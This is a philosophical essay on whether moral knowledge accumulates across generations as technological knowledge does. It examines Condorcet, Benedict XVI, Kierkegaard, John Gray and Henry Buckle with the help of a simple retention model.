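# Technological progress and moral progress: whether ethical knowledge accumulates as material knowledge does

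## What it means for knowledge to accumulate, and what moral progress could mean

Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century over whether moral progress follows the same pattern as scientific and technological progress. They disagree about whether people build on what earlier generations learned about right and wrong the way they build on earlier knowledge of the material world.

A doctor's work involves both sorts of learning. When she prescribes an antibiotic, she relies on decades of research that she does not have to repeat. If the same patient asks whether he is dying, she has to decide for herself whether to tell him the truth, even though many doctors have faced that decision before her and some wrote down what they thought.

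The asymmetry claim is that material knowledge accumulates but ethical knowledge or moral conduct does not, or not in the same way. Pope Benedict XVI stated it most sharply in 2007, and secular writers have made similar arguments. Ethical knowledge here means justified true belief about what is right, good or owed to others, if there are such truths.

The doctor example makes the asymmetry claim look plausible, but the contrast is less clean than it seems. She also has to judge for herself whether an antibiotic suits a particular patient, and nobody concludes from this that pharmacology fails to accumulate. Her teachers also told her that deceiving a patient needs a justification, and she may never have had to work out why. Anyone who holds the asymmetry claim therefore has to explain how the moral decision differs.

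Knowledge accumulates, in the sense used here, when each generation keeps what it inherits, uses it without redoing the work, and adds to it. All three are required. A library in a language nobody reads preserves knowledge, but nobody can use it. If every apprentice has to rediscover a craft by trial and error, the craft survives, but the apprentices spend their lives catching up. A school can copy out its founder's books for centuries and add nothing. In his 1750 lecture *On the Successive Advances of the Human Mind*, Turgot said this had happened in ancient Egypt and India, where priestly families treated the doctrines of old philosophers as hereditary property.

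The French mathematician Condorcet described how knowledge comes to meet the second condition, use without redoing, in *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, the last chapter of a history he wrote during the Revolution. In his account, a truth that took its discoverers enormous effort, and that only the most attentive minds could follow at first, gets simpler and simpler proofs until a person of ordinary ability can learn it. Peoples who come late to science can learn from books what Europeans found only after many errors, which leaves them time to find something new.

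### Beliefs, institutions, character and conduct

It is less obvious what might accumulate on the moral side. Moral progress can mean improvement in moral beliefs, in institutions such as laws and courts, in character (the motives and dispositions people act from) or in conduct. Musschenga and Meynen (2017), in *Moral Progress*, divide morality in much the same way and assume that its components depend on one another, so any moral progress will change all of them.

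The history of slavery makes that assumption hard to accept, except perhaps over very long stretches, because beliefs about slavery improved well before the institution did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* summarises the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's argument that many people believed the slave trade was wrong long before Britain abolished it. On his account, collective shame and a concern for honour finally moved them to act.

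A legal status can also vanish while people go on treating one another much as before. Condorcet, in *Sketch for an Historical Picture of the Advances of the Human Mind*, observed that domestic slavery disappeared from western Europe after the fall of Rome, when learning was at its lowest. He gave Christian preaching some of the credit, but thought the change would have come anyway, because the conquerors had serfs to work their land and serve in their houses. The change did little at first for the people concerned, since the serf was almost as dependent as the slave had been and his master treated him with more arrogance. Condorcet's history is rough and written to support a thesis, but the possibility he describes is real enough.

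Conduct also lags behind belief in more familiar cases. Many people in Western societies now find factory farming hard to justify, as a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, but most of them still buy its products. The same entry reproduces Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell's list of nine types of moral progress. These include better compliance with norms that people already accept, better moral concepts, and "proper demoralization", which means ceasing to condemn what was never wrong.

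Character is the hardest of these to observe. A slaveholder who frees his slaves because the law requires it has changed his conduct but perhaps nothing else. Musschenga and Meynen point out that moral motives are often unclear even to the person acting, so it is almost impossible in practice to find out whether people act from purer motives than their ancestors did.

The asymmetry claim is much easier to defend for some of these than for others. Few would deny that each person has to form a character and choose how to act in his or her own lifetime. It takes much more argument to show that a society that has come to believe slavery is wrong, and has outlawed it, is in no better position than one that has not.

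Accumulation also differs from progress. Musschenga and Meynen count a change as progress only if the later state is better overall and the earlier state helped to bring it about. Progress can include setbacks, but an architect who alters a design at random and happens to improve it has made no progress in designing. Accumulation requires no improvement, and the doctrine that accumulates need not be knowledge. Condorcet complained that scholastic moralists had built up ever finer classifications of sins by genus, species and seriousness. He thought most of this growing body of doctrine was ridiculous, though he allowed that it later helped people to ask better questions about motives and duties.

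### Whether there are moral truths

Moral beliefs can amount to knowledge only if there are moral truths. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. For a realist, slavery was wrong before anyone noticed, and people who came to see this made a discovery. Richard Boyd models moral progress on scientific progress, as growing success in describing a moral reality. Michael Huemer argues from progress to realism. He claims that torture, slavery and colonial rule have declined sharply, that societies have shifted in a coherent liberal direction, and that the best explanation is that liberal values are true. Dale Jamieson finds the idea of independent moral truths metaphysically incredible and prefers to explain morality by how it evolved and why it persists in creatures like us.

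Morality could improve even if there were no moral truths. Philip Kitcher treats morality as a kind of social technology, which early humans developed to repair what he calls altruism failures, in which members of a group ignored one another's wants. A tool can do its job better or worse without being true or false. Kitcher speaks of "progress from" rather than "progress to" because people can get away from a problem without approaching a fixed goal, just as an athlete can keep improving although no performance is perfect. On this view there would be no ethical knowledge as defined above, but there would be a stock of working solutions, and one could still ask whether generations keep it and add to it. One can therefore debate the asymmetry claim without first settling the dispute over realism.

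Thomas Nagel, a realist, thinks moral progress happens through both discovery and gradual development. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that the reasons against slavery were always open to human reasoning. But someone living under feudalism could not have grasped the reasons for freedom of religion, because they rest on ideas about the individual and the legitimacy of the state that people had not yet developed. If Nagel is right, some moral beliefs depend on earlier ones roughly as calculus depends on algebra, and a generation starting from nothing could not reach them.

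Anyone who speaks of moral improvement, realist or not, needs a standard to judge it by, and Musschenga and Meynen complain that the debate over realism provides no usable one. The most familiar candidate is the expanding circle, by which morality improves as concern widens from family and tribe to all humans and perhaps to animals. Ruth Macklin proposes two principles: a society is morally more advanced if its laws and customs tolerate less human suffering, and if they recognize human dignity and autonomy more fully. Jamieson lists paradigm cases of progress, including the abolition of war and slavery, the reduction of poverty and respect for animals, but concedes that the list may reflect the liberal culture of his own time. That possibility is a problem for the list, because a generation that judges the past by its own beliefs will nearly always find that earlier people were moving toward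 those beliefs.

### A counting device

A little arithmetic makes the idea of accumulation more exact. It is an illustration and measures nothing. Suppose that knowledge came in units. Let r be the retention share, the fraction of inherited knowledge that a generation keeps, and let d be the amount that each generation adds. Then:

next stock = r × present stock + d

Start from zero and let every generation add 10 units. The table gives the stock, rounded to whole units, for four values of r.

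| Retention share | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 10 | After 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| r = 0.9 | 10 | 19 | 65 | 99 | 100 |
| r = 0.99 | 10 | 20 | 96 | 395 | 1,000 |
| r = 1 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 500 | none |

With r = 0, each generation starts from nothing and the stock stays at 10. With r = 1, nothing is lost and the stock grows by 10 every generation without limit. With r = 0.9, the stock grows more and more slowly and levels off at 100. At that point each generation loses a tenth of what it inherits, or 10 units, and the 10 units it adds only replace them. In general, the limit is d / (1 − r) when r is below 1. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the limit, as does doubling d.

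In its strongest form, the asymmetry claim puts r at or near zero for ethics, meaning that people learn little or nothing from their ancestors about how to live. A milder form says only that r is lower for ethics than for technology, which would still open an enormous gap between the two given enough time. Someone who holds the milder form can accept that moral beliefs improved over the last few centuries, since r = 0.9 also produces steep growth early on. Early growth is a poor guide to the long-run limit. After ten generations, perhaps 250 or 300 years, a stock with r = 0.99 stands at 96 and one with r = 1 at 100, a difference too small for any historian to detect.

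The plateau also depends on each generation adding to the stock. If a generation at 100 units with r = 0.9 adds nothing, the stock drops to 90, and after a second such generation it drops to 81. With r = 1, the stock would stay at 100.

The device leaves out a good deal. Moral insights are not all the same size. In the sciences, d tends to grow with the stock because discoveries make further discoveries possible, and if Nagel is right, something similar may hold for parts of ethics. Beliefs, institutions and conduct could each have a different retention share. The retention share r also varies over time, even for material knowledge. Turgot described how the learning of the ancient world nearly perished when the western Roman Empire collapsed, and he credited the Church with saving much of it by keeping Latin in use.

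### Where the dispute began

INTERS, an encyclopedia of religion and science, describes the general modern notion of progress as combining two ideas, that knowledge accumulates and that moral and material conditions improve without limit. Turgot combined these ideas at the Sorbonne on 11 December 1750. He said that speech and writing had turned the knowledge of individuals into "a common treasure" that each generation enlarges and passes on, and that manners gradually soften even amid wars. But he admitted that only mathematics had made sure progress from the start, and in other fields he saw little but a history of errors.

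Condorcet thought people act badly mostly because they mistake their own interests, fall into habits through false calculation, or live under bad laws. He argued that better teaching and legal reform would therefore necessarily make moral practice advance along with moral science, and concluded that human goodness was open to "indefinite improvement". A note by Keith Michael Baker in his translation of Condorcet's *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* (2004) explains that the French word for perfectibility suggested betterment more than absolute perfection.

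Rousseau made the opposing case in the same year as Turgot's lecture. His *Discourse on the Sciences and the Arts* won the Academy of Dijon's prize for an essay on whether the restoration of the sciences and arts had helped to purify morals. He argued that souls had grown corrupt as the sciences and arts advanced, as regularly as the tides follow the moon. His evidence is a series of cases (Egypt, Athens, Rome) in which learning and decline went together, which hardly proves that one caused the other. His claim is also stronger than the asymmetry claim, which says only that goodness fails to grow as knowledge does, whereas he thought it shrank. But he was writing about character and conduct, as when he says that the Romans had practised virtue until they began to study it.

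Condorcet's own history posed a problem for his argument. Europeans revived slavery in the New World, in a crueller form, in the same era that Kepler and Galileo worked out the laws of motion of planets and falling bodies. Condorcet blamed mercantile greed. But his argument depends on people doing what they understand to be right, and a free person can choose not to.

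## The argument from freedom: every generation decides anew

Condorcet neglected the possibility that people may know what is right and freely refuse to do it. Benedict XVI takes it up in *Spe Salvi* (2007), an encyclical, or formal papal letter to the Catholic Church, about Christian hope. He discusses progress because he thinks modern Europeans moved their hope from God to science, and later to politics. He traces this change from Francis Bacon, the English philosopher who expected science to restore human mastery over nature, through the French Revolution to Marx. In Benedict's view, Marx assumed that people would behave well once the economy was in order, and forgot that they are also free to do evil.

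The Spanish bishop Conesa (2022) points out in *El diálogo crítico del cristianismo con la modernidad* that this history leaves out Condorcet. He also explains that earlier Christian thinkers believed in progress but thought people could reverse it, because it depended on their free choices. Enlightenment writers came to see it as linear, irreversible and necessary. Benedict is defending the earlier view.

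### The argument step by step

Benedict grants that material knowledge accumulates. People understand the structure of matter better, their inventions grow more advanced, and their mastery of nature increases continuously. But he denies that there is a "similar possibility of accumulation" in "ethical awareness and moral decision-making".

Benedict's first premise is that moral decisions have to be free. If a policeman seizes a thief's arm and makes him return a wallet, the owner gets her wallet back, but the thief has made no moral decision. He applies the same reasoning to the whole world, and says that a world without freedom could not be good.

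Benedict adds that nobody can make a free decision for someone else in advance. A father can tell his daughter never to betray a friend, explain why, and set her a good example, but she still has to decide when the temptation comes. If his decision settled hers, she would not be free. Benedict concludes that in fundamental decisions "every person and every generation is a new beginning".

Ethics therefore does not build up from one generation to the next as technology does, because people inherit the two differently. An electric lamp lights the room for anyone who presses the switch, even someone who thinks the theory of electricity is nonsense, but a rule against torture protects a prisoner only if the guards accept it. Benedict says that the moral inheritance can never be self-evident as material inventions are, and that it is not ready to hand like a tool. It comes to people as an appeal,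 which they can turn down.

The word "similar" limits Benedict's claim in *Spe salvi* (2007). In the German text, he speaks of *addierbarer Fortschritt*, progress that can be added up, and denies that ethics has *gleichartige Addierbarkeit*, addability of the same kind. On this wording, morality may well improve, but a generation cannot treat its predecessors' moral gains as a total to which it need only add its own. The English text is less exact, since it limits "incremental progress" to the material sphere, which sounds as if morality could never improve bit by bit.

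### What Benedict concedes, and what he concludes

Benedict says that new generations can still build on the knowledge and experience of those who came before, and can draw on "the moral treasury of the whole of humanity". He also says that humanity must grow morally for progress to deserve the name, which suggests that he thinks such growth is possible.

In terms of the counting device, he says that each generation chooses the retention share r, not that r is zero for ethics. Suppose five generations each keep everything they inherit and add 10 units. The stock reaches 50. If the sixth keeps only a fifth of that and adds 10 units of its own, the stock falls to 20, where it stood after the second generation. The sixth generation may be just as thoughtful as the others, since it adds as much as they did. Three more generations would have to keep everything and add 10 units each to bring the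 stock back to 50.

Benedict concludes from this that good structures, such as sound laws and courts, are necessary but never sufficient, because they work only when people's convictions lead them to freely accept the social order. A country can copy another's constitution word for word and still have judges who take bribes. Each community has to gain these convictions anew.

Benedict also concludes that nobody can establish a good order for ever. In his view, anyone who promises a better world that is sure to last is overlooking human freedom and making a false promise. He argues that a structure that could irrevocably guarantee a good state of the world would deny people's freedom, and so would not be a good structure.

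He softens this in paragraph 25, saying that every generation should set up convincing structures of freedom and of good. These can guide the next generation in using its freedom and so give "a certain guarantee also for the future", always within human limits. If one generation can guide the next, it can affect how much the next one keeps, so r is no longer independent of the past.

### Kierkegaard's earlier version

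The Danish philosopher Kierkegaard had made a more radical claim in *Fear and Trembling* (1843). In the epilogue he allows that one generation may learn all sorts of things from another, but not what is genuinely human, by which he means passion, and above all love and faith. "No generation has learned from another to love", he writes, and none has a shorter task than the one before, unless that earlier generation shirked its own.

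Kierkegaard was writing against contemporaries who wanted to "go further" than faith, as if it were a stage that earlier generations had completed for them. He compares them to children on a holiday who have run through all their games before noon and ask for a new one. He thinks this shows that they lack the seriousness that belongs to play, not that they are more advanced than children who could make the familiar game last all day. He ends with a disciple of Heraclitus who wanted to go further than his master. Heraclitus had said that one cannot pass through the same stream twice. The disciple said that one cannot do it even once, which turned a saying about change into a denial that anything moves.

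Kierkegaard's reason differs from Benedict's. Benedict thinks people can refuse their moral inheritance, whereas Kierkegaard thinks love can't be inherited at all. A man whose parents loved each other for fifty years still starts his own marriage from the beginning. In the counting device, r would be zero for love in every generation, including the most dutiful.

To the objection that children learn to love by being loved, Kierkegaard could reply that a loving home makes the task easier to recognise but does no part of it for them. His claim is hard to refute partly because it covers so little. He is writing about passion and faith, not institutions, so a society could abolish slavery permanently without contradicting him. In the terms used earlier, he is talking about character, where the asymmetry claim is easiest to defend. Benedict also makes claims about laws and the social order, so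 he has more to prove.

The similarity between them is not evidence that Benedict took the argument from Kierkegaard. In the paragraphs leading up to it, Benedict argues with Bacon, Kant, Marx and Adorno. Conesa adds to this list the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch, whom Benedict does not name but knew as a colleague at Tübingen in the late 1960s.

### Decisions and knowledge

Benedict's argument has an obvious gap. He says that neither ethical awareness nor moral decision-making accumulates as material knowledge does, because people must always make their decisions anew. This reason concerns decisions and does not obviously apply to awareness, if awareness means knowing what is right. Smokers decide anew each day whether to smoke, yet medical knowledge about smoking and cancer keeps growing. If moral knowledge is like medical knowledge in this respect, Benedict has shown only that greater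 moral knowledge does not guarantee better conduct.

He might reply that he never meant to deny that knowledge grows, since he says himself that people can build on what earlier generations knew. This reply avoids the mistake but weakens his conclusion, because the asymmetry would then hold for conduct but remain unproven for ethical knowledge.

A better reply is that in ethics the will affects what people are able to see. Later in the encyclical, in a passage on prayer, Benedict XVI writes that a person is to blame for the numbness of his conscience and for his inability to recognise the evil in himself. If so, moral awareness depends partly on decisions. A man who lives off forced labour has a strong motive not to examine whether it is wrong, and over the years he may lose the ability to see that it is. Few people have as strong a motive to misjudge physical facts such as the boiling point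 of water.

Stored knowledge is what is written down or otherwise available, while held knowledge is what people believe and act on. A slaveholder's numb conscience keeps him from believing moral knowledge that is still available in books. If enough people are like him, a society's held knowledge can shrink while its stored knowledge keeps growing. I think this is the most defensible reading of Benedict's claim about awareness, and it fits his remark that conviction does not exist on its own.

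The reply is limited because Benedict is writing about failing to recognise one's own guilt, and a person can fail in this while keeping the general principle. Most liars believe that lying is wrong but tell themselves that what they said was not really a lie. Such self-deception impairs how people apply moral principles much more often than their grasp of the principles, so it gives no general reason to expect each generation to lose the principles it inherited. To support that expectation, Benedict would need a further argument, perhaps that people cannot properly take moral beliefs on trust from others at all.

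### The price of refusal

People can also refuse or lose scientific knowledge. Turgot thought the learning of the ancient world had nearly perished with the western Roman Empire. Some parents refuse vaccines, and governments have ignored sound advice about floods and famines. Most scientific findings are not self-evident either. Few people can see for themselves that microbes cause disease, and most who believe it do so because others told them. If people's freedom to refuse knowledge stopped it from accumulating, scientific knowledge would not accumulate either.

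Benedict's word "self-evident" therefore cannot mean that everyone must accept an invention. The best way to develop his point is to compare the consequences of refusing a tool with those of refusing a moral claim. Refusing a working tool usually harms the refuser, and soon. A farmer who will not plant a better variety of wheat harvests less than his neighbours the next summer, and he or his children will probably change their minds. Refusing a moral claim often harms someone else. The planter who would not believe that slavery was wrong kept his income and his workers, who suffered for his error.

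This is a reason to expect r to be lower for ethics, and it does not depend on any special view of freedom. In both fields people are free to reject what they inherit. After a lapse, self-interest keeps pulling r back towards 1 for tools, but for moral claims it may do nothing to restore r and can lower it further.

The contrast is imperfect. A parent who refuses a vaccine puts other people's children at risk as well as her own, and a factory owner can ignore the chemistry of a river for decades if the people it poisons live downstream. Moral mistakes can also hurt the person who makes them, since a merchant who thinks cheating is harmless may lose his customers. The contrast is therefore between knowledge whose neglect hurts the person who neglects it and knowledge whose neglect hurts others, which only roughly matches the division between material and moral knowledge.

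People can also shift some of the burden of a refusal onto those who refuse. A law that fines or imprisons slaveholders does this, and so does the kind of shame that Appiah thinks moved the British. Neither takes away anyone's freedom in the sense that Benedict cares about, since a person can still break the law and bear the disgrace. Institutions may therefore do more than he suggests, because they can raise r without deciding for anybody.

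Earlier generations can also remove some decisions. Most people alive today have never had to decide whether to buy a slave, because earlier generations closed the markets. This does not seem to have made them less free in any way that makes the world less good. Benedict wrote that others can never "simply" make our decisions for us, and he could correctly point out that traffickers still buy and sell people and that a legislature could repeal the laws against slavery. But because of what earlier generations did, a trafficker who has to hide from the police faces a different choice from a Roman citizen at a public auction.

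### Whether freedom rules out a reliable trend

When Benedict moves from "every person" to "every generation", he treats millions of separate decisions as one, which makes a general refusal of the moral inheritance look more likely than it may be. A generation has no single will, and the free decisions of many people can add up to something quite predictable. Every driver is free to run a red light, for example, yet traffic engineers design junctions on the assumption that nearly all drivers will stop.

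His defenders can answer that people do not decide independently when it matters most. Fear, propaganda and a wish to go along with the neighbours can move millions in the same direction, so that their mistakes no longer cancel out. Drivers stop at red lights partly because they see others stop, and they may start ignoring the lights when they see others do so.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each generation has a one in ten chance of throwing away four fifths of what it inherits, and otherwise keeps everything. The chance of avoiding such a loss is about 35 percent over ten generations and about half of one percent over fifty. If each generation also adds 10 units, the average stock across many such histories rises far above the 10 units a generation could reach alone, but levels off at 125.

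Now suppose that each generation educates the next so well that the risk halves every time, from one in ten to one in twenty and so on. The chance that the great loss never comes, however long history lasts, is then about 81 percent. So even if every generation could refuse, it does not follow that one eventually will. But if the risk never falls below some fixed level, even one in a thousand per generation, a loss is bound to come given enough time.

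Benedict's statement that human freedom is "always fragile" amounts to saying that there is such a floor. He may be right, but this is a claim about how people behave, and it does not follow from the idea of freedom alone. We do not call a woman unfree because her friends can be certain she would never torture a child. Her reliability comes from her own convictions, which Benedict accepts; he objects to structures that would secure good conduct from outside. So if a society became reliable because almost everyone in it was like her, the argument from freedom would give no reason to think it less good or less free.

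The argument refutes the view that moral progress is automatic or that a political arrangement can make it permanent. Benedict was arguing against this view, and Conesa also reads him as denying that progress is automatic. The argument does not show by itself that moral gains usually fail to last. Even the milder form of the asymmetry claim also requires that people refuse moral knowledge more often than material knowledge, or recover more slowly from refusing it. The difference in who bears the consequences of refusal is a reason to expect this, but we can learn only from history how large the effect is.

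### Leo XIV on moral progress

Leo XIV returns to the subject more hopefully in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical of May 2026 on artificial intelligence. He repeats Benedict in part, writing in paragraph 91 that no one can establish once and for all how to live out social relationships in the light of the Gospel, and that this remains a task for one generation after another.

In paragraphs 123 to 125, though, he treats history as evidence that people can make moral gains and give them lasting form. His examples include the founding of the International Committee of the Red Cross in 1863, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, the Refugee Convention of 1951 and the long process that ended in the abolition of slavery, which he calls "not only a legal shift but a transformation of conscience". All of these met resistance, and he says that moral progress is nearly always long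 and demanding, often with setbacks. Goodness, he writes, "does not advance automatically", and beginning again, even after a defeat, takes perseverance, memory and inner conversion.

The phrase about conscience is hard to reconcile with Benedict's denial that ethical awareness accumulates. If abolition changed people's consciences as well as their laws, and later generations grew up with that change, they had a different moral starting point from their great-grandparents. Leo makes this more explicit in paragraph 176, on the Church's own record. He says one cannot judge the past as though "the moral criteria that matured over time" had always been available. Fifteenth-century popes issued bulls that regulated and legitimised forms of subjugation, including in some cases the enslavement of "infidels". As late as 1866 the Holy Office, the Vatican's authority on doctrine, distinguished between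 moral and immoral aspects of slavery. Leo XIII condemned slavery formally and universally in 1888. The present pope describes this as growth in the Church's understanding of truths it had always possessed, says it took eighteen centuries, and asks for pardon.

That passage reads clearly as a description of accumulating ethical knowledge, at least within one institution that keeps unusually good records. It also supports the idea that self-interest can dull moral perception, because Leo admits in a note that political and sometimes economic needs overcame the demands of the Gospel.

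So Leo XIV does soften Benedict's claim, though how much depends on which version of it is meant. He plainly accepts incremental moral progress, whereas the English text of *Spe Salvi* limits incremental progress to the material sphere. But he does not contradict the narrower claim that moral gains cannot be added up as inventions can, since he calls them fragile and says that people have to sustain them. The two popes also mean different things by starting again. For Benedict, every generation is a new beginning simply because it is free, even if its parents did everything right. Leo is describing people who begin again after a defeat and need memory to do it, so they must have kept something.

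Leo's emphasis on memory also raises a kind of loss that has little to do with freedom. In paragraph 191 he worries that first-hand accounts of the Holocaust and the two world wars are disappearing, and that distorted versions of the past are obscuring the lessons people had learned. A generation in that position may never have properly received those lessons, and r would fall without anyone having decided to reject them.

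## Two secular arguments: moral gains can always be lost, and moral truths are old

The British philosopher John Gray also thinks that people constantly lose moral lessons without deciding to reject them, but his argument relies on neither God nor free will. In *An illusion with a future*, an essay from the start of this century, he accepts that science is cumulative and that ethics and politics sometimes improve, but he denies that these improvements accumulate.

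His argument is easily confused with one that the English historian Henry Thomas Buckle made in *History of Civilization in England* (1857). Buckle thought people had known the essentials of morality for thousands of years and had added nothing to them since. Both men deny that ethics grows as science does, but they disagree about whether the growth of science makes people behave better.

### Gray on gains that do not last

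Gray thinks some ways of life are bad for everyone, so he is not a relativist. He counts the emancipation of women and the abolition of torture as real advances. But he also thinks good things conflict, as justice does with mercy and personal freedom with social cohesion. A judge who spares a young thief from prison is merciful to him and perhaps unjust to the people he robbed. No discovery will remove the conflict, because people will always need both justice and mercy. Gray regards ethics and politics as practical skills for coping with such conflicts. He says these skills are hard to pass on, so each generation has to learn them afresh and may easily lose them.

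Science gives people more power to get what they want, but Gray thinks it hardly changes their needs and failings, so they use new knowledge in old quarrels. Weapons of mass destruction are one of his examples. States want them because of political conflicts that science cannot settle, and they can build them because scientific knowledge has spread.

In an interview with VICE about his book *The Silence of Animals*, Gray defines progress as an advance in which each achievement becomes the basis for later ones and, over time, gets "more and more irreversible". Science and technology advance this way. Believers in moral progress think that a society that abolishes slavery can then build democracy on that achievement, but Gray says history does not support this view.

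Gray's main example is torture. The United States had banned it, but George W. Bush's government relaxed the ban. In February 2003 Gray had published a satire in the style of Jonathan Swift, arguing that the struggle for human rights would require torture. People found it perversely pessimistic, but the photographs from Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq appeared afterwards. Gray says that genuine moral advances were "lost in an instant", and that this happened in a great democracy rather than an obscure dictatorship.

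The political theorist Jacob Levy, quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why Moral Progress Is Not Inevitable*, holds a similar view. He says that moral knowledge does not compound as scientific and economic knowledge does, and that new technical powers can produce new evils, such as the Holocaust, which he says was not just a bigger pogrom. The same post points out that most of the world abolished slavery and serfdom in the nineteenth century, but communist and fascist governments used slave labour on an enormous scale in the twentieth.

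Gray and Benedict both trace the modern faith in progress to a Christian hope that people transferred to science, and Gray finds the doctrine of original sin more realistic than the hopes of the Enlightenment. But Benedict thinks moral gains are insecure because people are free to refuse them, while Gray thinks a generation that sincerely wanted to keep all its parents' moral gains could still fail. For example, officials who authorise torture after a terrorist attack may care about human rights and believe they are protecting innocent people.

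### Whether "can be lost" means "does not accumulate"

Gray's definition of progress requires gains to be permanent, but accumulation does not. A woman who saves money every month for thirty years has accumulated savings, even if her bank could fail tomorrow. Losing the money would not change the fact that she had saved it.

People can lose technical knowledge too. Gray himself writes that human knowledge grew only intermittently for most of history. Builders in western Europe largely gave up concrete after the fall of Rome and did not use it on a large scale again until modern times. If the possibility of loss showed that ethical knowledge does not accumulate, it would show the same about engineering knowledge.

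Gray could fairly answer that such losses have become very rare in science but remain common in ethics. He thinks only a catastrophe greater than any we can realistically imagine could stop science now. But this is the weaker form of the asymmetry claim, about how often people lose moral gains and how fast they recover them. One country's return to torture cannot establish it. The psychologist Steven Pinker has used long-run data to dispute Gray's view on this question.

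The speed of recovery helps to distinguish knowledge that people have lost from knowledge they never had. Suppose a society has 100 units of knowledge and loses 80. If no trace of the lost knowledge survives in books, laws or memory, and each generation discovers 10 units, the society needs eight generations to get back to 100. If the books survive, people can still use their ancestors' work. If each generation then relearns half of what is missing, the stock rises to 60, 80 and then 90 in three generations. The Abu Ghraib photographs probably would not have caused a scandal if people had forgotten why torture is wrong. Much of the public still believed it was wrong, even though the guards had abused prisoners.

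Gray's other reason, that each generation has to learn ethical skills afresh, does not rule out progress either. Every surgeon has to learn to cut and stitch, as her teachers did, but she also learns operations that nobody could perform a century ago. Medicine has advanced even though human bodies, like human needs, have stayed much the same.

The comparison with surgery only partly answers Gray, because surgeons can usually agree on whether a patient has recovered, while people who rank justice and mercy differently may never agree on which compromise was better. When they cannot agree, it is hard to tell whether a skill has improved or merely changed. But Gray calls the abolition of torture an advance, so he must think people can sometimes tell.

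In places he makes the stronger claim that moral gains will disappear, not just that they can. He agrees with thinkers such as Hume, who he says expected one generation to lose what another had gained. Unchanging needs make such losses possible but not certain. The post on The Volokh Conspiracy warns about complacency, but it rejects both the idea that moral development must run in cycles and the idea that it must improve.

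### Buckle's argument from a constant cause

Buckle wanted to turn history into a science with laws. He starts by observing that the ordinary standard of conduct varies between countries and generations. He sees no proof that people are born better or cleverer than they used to be. As far as anyone knows, a child born in the most civilised part of Europe has no natural advantage over one born among what he calls barbarians. The difference between them must come from the opinions and knowledge around them as they grow up.

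He then asks whether moral or intellectual causes explain the changes in conduct. He argues that the cause must itself have changed, because "a stationary agent can only produce a stationary effect", and he thinks moral principles have not changed. His list of the essentials includes doing good to others, loving one's neighbour, forgiving enemies, restraining one's passions and respecting one's superiors. He says people have known these for thousands of years, and that all the sermons and textbooks since have added "not one jot or tittle". He concludes that the cause must be intellectual knowledge, which has grown enormously.

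Buckle cites others who held the same view of morals. Kant thought moral philosophy had not advanced beyond the ancients, and the Scottish jurist Sir James Mackintosh wrote that "Morality admits no discoveries". Mackintosh's explanation was that the facts that lead people to moral rules are as obvious to the simplest person as to a philosopher, while the facts of the physical sciences are remote and endlessly varied. If he is right, people learned nearly everything about morality early on because the facts they needed were easy to see.

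In the counting device, Buckle's moral truths have r = 1 and d = 0, so the stock neither shrinks nor grows. But he says self-discipline and self-sacrifice are "begun by each anew", and the effects of even the greatest kindness rarely outlive the generation that saw it begin. This view is close to Benedict's and Kierkegaard's, but it concerns character and conduct rather than knowledge.

The inference from a constant cause is incomplete, because a change can depend on something constant even if that thing cannot by itself explain why the change happened when it did. If a dropped match burns down a barn, the match explains the timing of the fire, but the fire also needed the oxygen that had been there for years. Old moral principles may be necessary in the same way. News that factory children are falling ill leads to a new law only if enough people already think it wrong to harm children. Buckle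 comes close to admitting this when he says that civilisation requires both the willingness to do one's duty and the knowledge of how to do it.

He foresaw one objection, that old principles could have new effects if people spread them more energetically. He replied that medieval Europe had more churches for its population and far more clergy than the Europe of his own day, and that it had more religious writing than all other writing put together. That shows how much preaching there was, but not how many people believed it.

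### Persecution and war

Buckle tests his theory on the two evils he thinks have caused the most suffering. The first is religious persecution. Most persecutors, he argues, were sincere and upright. Marcus Aurelius, one of the best Roman emperors, persecuted the Christians, while the depraved Commodus and Elagabalus left them alone because they cared only for their own pleasures. The historian Llorente, a bitter enemy of the Spanish Inquisition who had read its private papers, did not attack the inquisitors' moral character. If a man believes that heretics will go to hell and has the power to suppress heresy, then the more conscientious he is, the more he will persecute. Buckle concludes that only knowledge could stop such people.

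Buckle argues that moralists can teach only one thing about war, that defensive wars are just and offensive wars unjust. Medieval people knew this perfectly well, he says, yet they fought almost constantly. He offers to give up his view if anyone can name a single evil of war that moralists have discovered in the last thousand years.

Buckle credited the decline of war to three advances in knowledge. Gunpowder made weapons costly and hard to use, so rulers came to rely on professional armies and most men took up peaceful work. Economists showed that a country gains nothing by impoverishing its neighbours, so merchants stopped favouring war. Steam travel brought the French and the English together, and they found they had been wrong about each other. British railway passengers rose from 19 million in 1842 to more than 86 million in 1852, and he thought every new railway helped guarantee peace.

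The case of persecution shows that good intentions can do terrible harm when they rest on false beliefs, but not that they never do any good, since a ruler as indifferent as Commodus would have done nothing to protect the Christians from anyone else. The argument about war relied on a peace of nearly forty years among the great powers. Even before the First World War, Merz (1906) wrote that Buckle's theories had attracted great but short-lived attention and soon became antiquated.

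### Whether anyone has added to moral truth

The American philosopher John Fiske, in *Mr. Buckle's Fallacies* (1879), noticed that the example of persecution counts against Buckle. On Buckle's own account, the inquisitors did not know that it was wrong to interfere with other people's religion. Buckle and his readers knew it, so people had learned something about their obligations.

Buckle could say that people learned a new fact, for instance that force does not change anyone's sincere beliefs, and drew the moral conclusion by applying the old rule of doing good to others. He could redescribe almost any moral discovery as an old principle plus a new fact. But some people think it wrong to force a person's conscience even where force would work, and they do not get that belief from any fact about consequences. Fiske also saw that Buckle could save his claim by counting as morality only the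 precepts that people knew three thousand years ago, but the claim would then be true merely by definition.

Fiske's other examples are weaker. His favourite is the rule that governments should not interfere with trade. He calls it as much a moral law as the rule against stealing, though he admits that many still deny it. He also mentions Macedonian tribes that shamed any man who had never killed an enemy. This shows that some peoples lacked the rule against killing, but it doesn't show that anyone discovered the rule recently.

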